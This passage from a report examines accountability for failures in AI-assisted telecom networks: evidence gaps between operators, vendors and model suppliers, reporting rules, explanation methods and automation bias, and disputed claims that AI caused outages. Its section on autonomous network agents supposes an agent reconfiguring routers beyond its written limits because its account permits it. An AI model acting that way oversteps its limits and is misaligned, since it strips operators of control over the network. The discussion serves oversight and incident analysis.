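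A snapshot also leaves out anything that nobody copied. Restarting a crashed program clears its memory, which may hold the only trace of the error. Operators can preserve that memory by taking one faulty machine out of service without restarting it and repairing the rest. Even then, the condition of the radio links at the time of the failure is lost.

### What each company can see

A network failure often crosses the boundaries between companies. Even the laboratory network that Basaran and Dressler built combines a Foxconn radio unit, NVIDIA software for processing the radio signal, open-source network software from OpenAirInterface and a controller from the O-RAN Software Community. In a commercial network, the parties typically hold different parts of the evidence:

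| Company | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Alarms, KPIs, configuration history, complaints from users | Training data, model weights, vendors' source code |
| Equipment vendor | Design and internal logs of its equipment, fault reports from other customers | Data from other vendors' equipment, the full effect on users |
| Model supplier | Training data, weights, test results, version history | Live inputs and what happened after each output |

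A firmware update could change the scale on which a radio unit reports signal quality, causing a third-party xApp to forecast throughput far too low. The operator would see that the forecasts went wrong after the update. The equipment vendor would know that the scale had changed but might never have heard of the xApp. The model supplier would know which scale the training data used but would not see the live readings. A feature attribution would correctly point to signal quality, but each company could still conclude that its own part was working as designed.

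The company legally responsible for reporting a failure may not hold the evidence needed to explain it. The American rules cover a vendor that runs part of the network on the operator's behalf, but exclude equipment makers and vendors that do not run or provide networks or services for communications providers. The operator therefore has to swear to the accuracy of a report about an xApp whose inner workings it may be unable to inspect. Under the AI Act, the main duty to report falls on the supplier, who may have to wait for the operator's logs. If a failure fell under both NIS2 and the AI Act, two companies could file reports that name different causes, each consistent with the records that company had.

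Contracts can close some of these gaps. An operator could require a supplier to keep every released version, record which units its inputs must use, and answer questions about an incident within days. If the supplier took three weeks to reply, any report filed within the 15-day limit would be incomplete. In turn, the operator could promise to save and share the component's inputs.

Agents that change the network need further records, because someone must account for their authority to act. Bilal and colleagues propose an "operational assurance contract" for each level of autonomy. It specifies which tools an agent may use to read data, which it may use to make changes, which checks it cannot bypass, and what duties apply for rollback and audit. Their survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that only retrieve data and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change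 configurations. They also warn that a document describing an agent's limits does not enforce them. If the agent's account has permission to reconfigure every router, a written rule against doing so will help assign blame afterwards but will not stop the command.

### Do explanations help people find faults?

Human oversight works only if the overseer can tell when a system is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An explanation might reduce this tendency by exposing a mistake, or increase it by making a mistake look well founded.

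Very little research has tested which of these happens with network engineers. Basaran and Dressler, for example, justify their explanation method by saying that operators need to trust AI decisions. Its fidelity was higher than SHAP's in 99% of the time windows, with a median gain of 0.41 in R². They also measured delay and graphics processor load. No engineers took part, so the results don't show whether the method would help them find faults faster or more often.

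The studies that did involve people addressed somewhat different questions. Alibaba's operators found faulty devices faster with BiAn, but they also received a ranking of devices with the explanation, and the ranking alone might have saved as much time. The two experts who judged Rezaei's texts and the three who rated QoEReasoner's reports did not have to use them to repair anything. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, some participants recommended a defective classifier even though its attributions revealed the defect. That is a reason for concern, but it is weak evidence about how a trained engineer with logs and alarms to consult would act.

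A useful experiment would give engineers the same planted faults with a correct explanation, a wrong one or none. It would need to report separately how often they accept right and wrong outputs, because overall accuracy can hide over-trust. In an invented case, a model is right in 80 of 100 alarms. Without explanations, engineers accept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so they judge 72 + 10 = 82 alarms correctly. With explanations, they accept all the right answers but also 80% of the wrong ones, so they judge 80 + 4 = 84 correctly. Their overall accuracy rises even though they catch only 4 of the model's 20 mistakes, down from 10.

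During an incident, the same habits would make engineers with explanations less accurate than those without. If the model is right in only 40 of 100 alarms, the engineers without explanations judge 36 + 30 = 66 correctly, and those with explanations judge 40 + 12 = 52 correctly. Researchers who tested mostly normal cases would have recommended the explanations.

### Claims that AI caused an outage

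The public increasingly asks whether AI caused a large failure, often before anyone has established the cause. For example, Microsoft 365 failed worldwide on 12 November 2026, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flight departures across the United States because of trouble in its air traffic control network. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft said its outage was unrelated to cyber activity or AI agents, and that the FAA's administrator said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

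Microsoft backed its statement with a fairly specific preliminary account. Its networking gateway servers had contained a software defect since July. About 14% of server capacity was already unavailable for an unrelated reason, which would have given each remaining server roughly 16% more traffic if the load was spread evenly. A routine switch of Microsoft Teams traffic to backup systems then added to the load. Servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the remaining ones, and at the worst point more than 80% were unresponsive. The failure also took down Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, which had not caused it.

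The FAA had less evidence. It had found that old telecommunications equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and it had narrowed the search to two sites. At one of them, the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. Investigators were still looking for the defective equipment and the root cause when the administrator said there was no evidence of AI. His statement reasonably summarized what they had found by then, but a finding that AI played no part would require knowing what caused the failure.

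The FAA's repairs also show how restoring service can conflict with keeping evidence. Blocking both sites helped to stabilise the network and could leave their equipment in its faulty state for inspection. As a precaution, the FAA then disabled a broadcasting function on the new routers. That was sensible with flights grounded, but it changed the devices under suspicion, so investigators would need a record of their earlier settings.

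Companies have an interest in denying that AI caused a failure, and they also hold most of the evidence. Amazon, for example, disputed that AI was to blame for a December 2025 disruption at its cloud division, AWS. Outsiders can rarely check such a denial, or an accusation, without the logs.

"AI caused the outage" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an agent issued a harmful command, a learned controller chose a bad setting, or a programmer accepted faulty code from an AI assistant. Microsoft's statement that AI agents were not involved clearly addresses the first possibility, but by itself it would not establish who or what wrote the defective code in July.

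Even with a full account of a failure, people can disagree about whether to call it an AI failure. Cloudflare's oversized file, for example, existed only to supply a learned model, but the model did not cause the crash. To test a claim that AI caused a failure, an investigator needs to know which component acted, what it did, and whether the service would still have failed if it had acted correctly.
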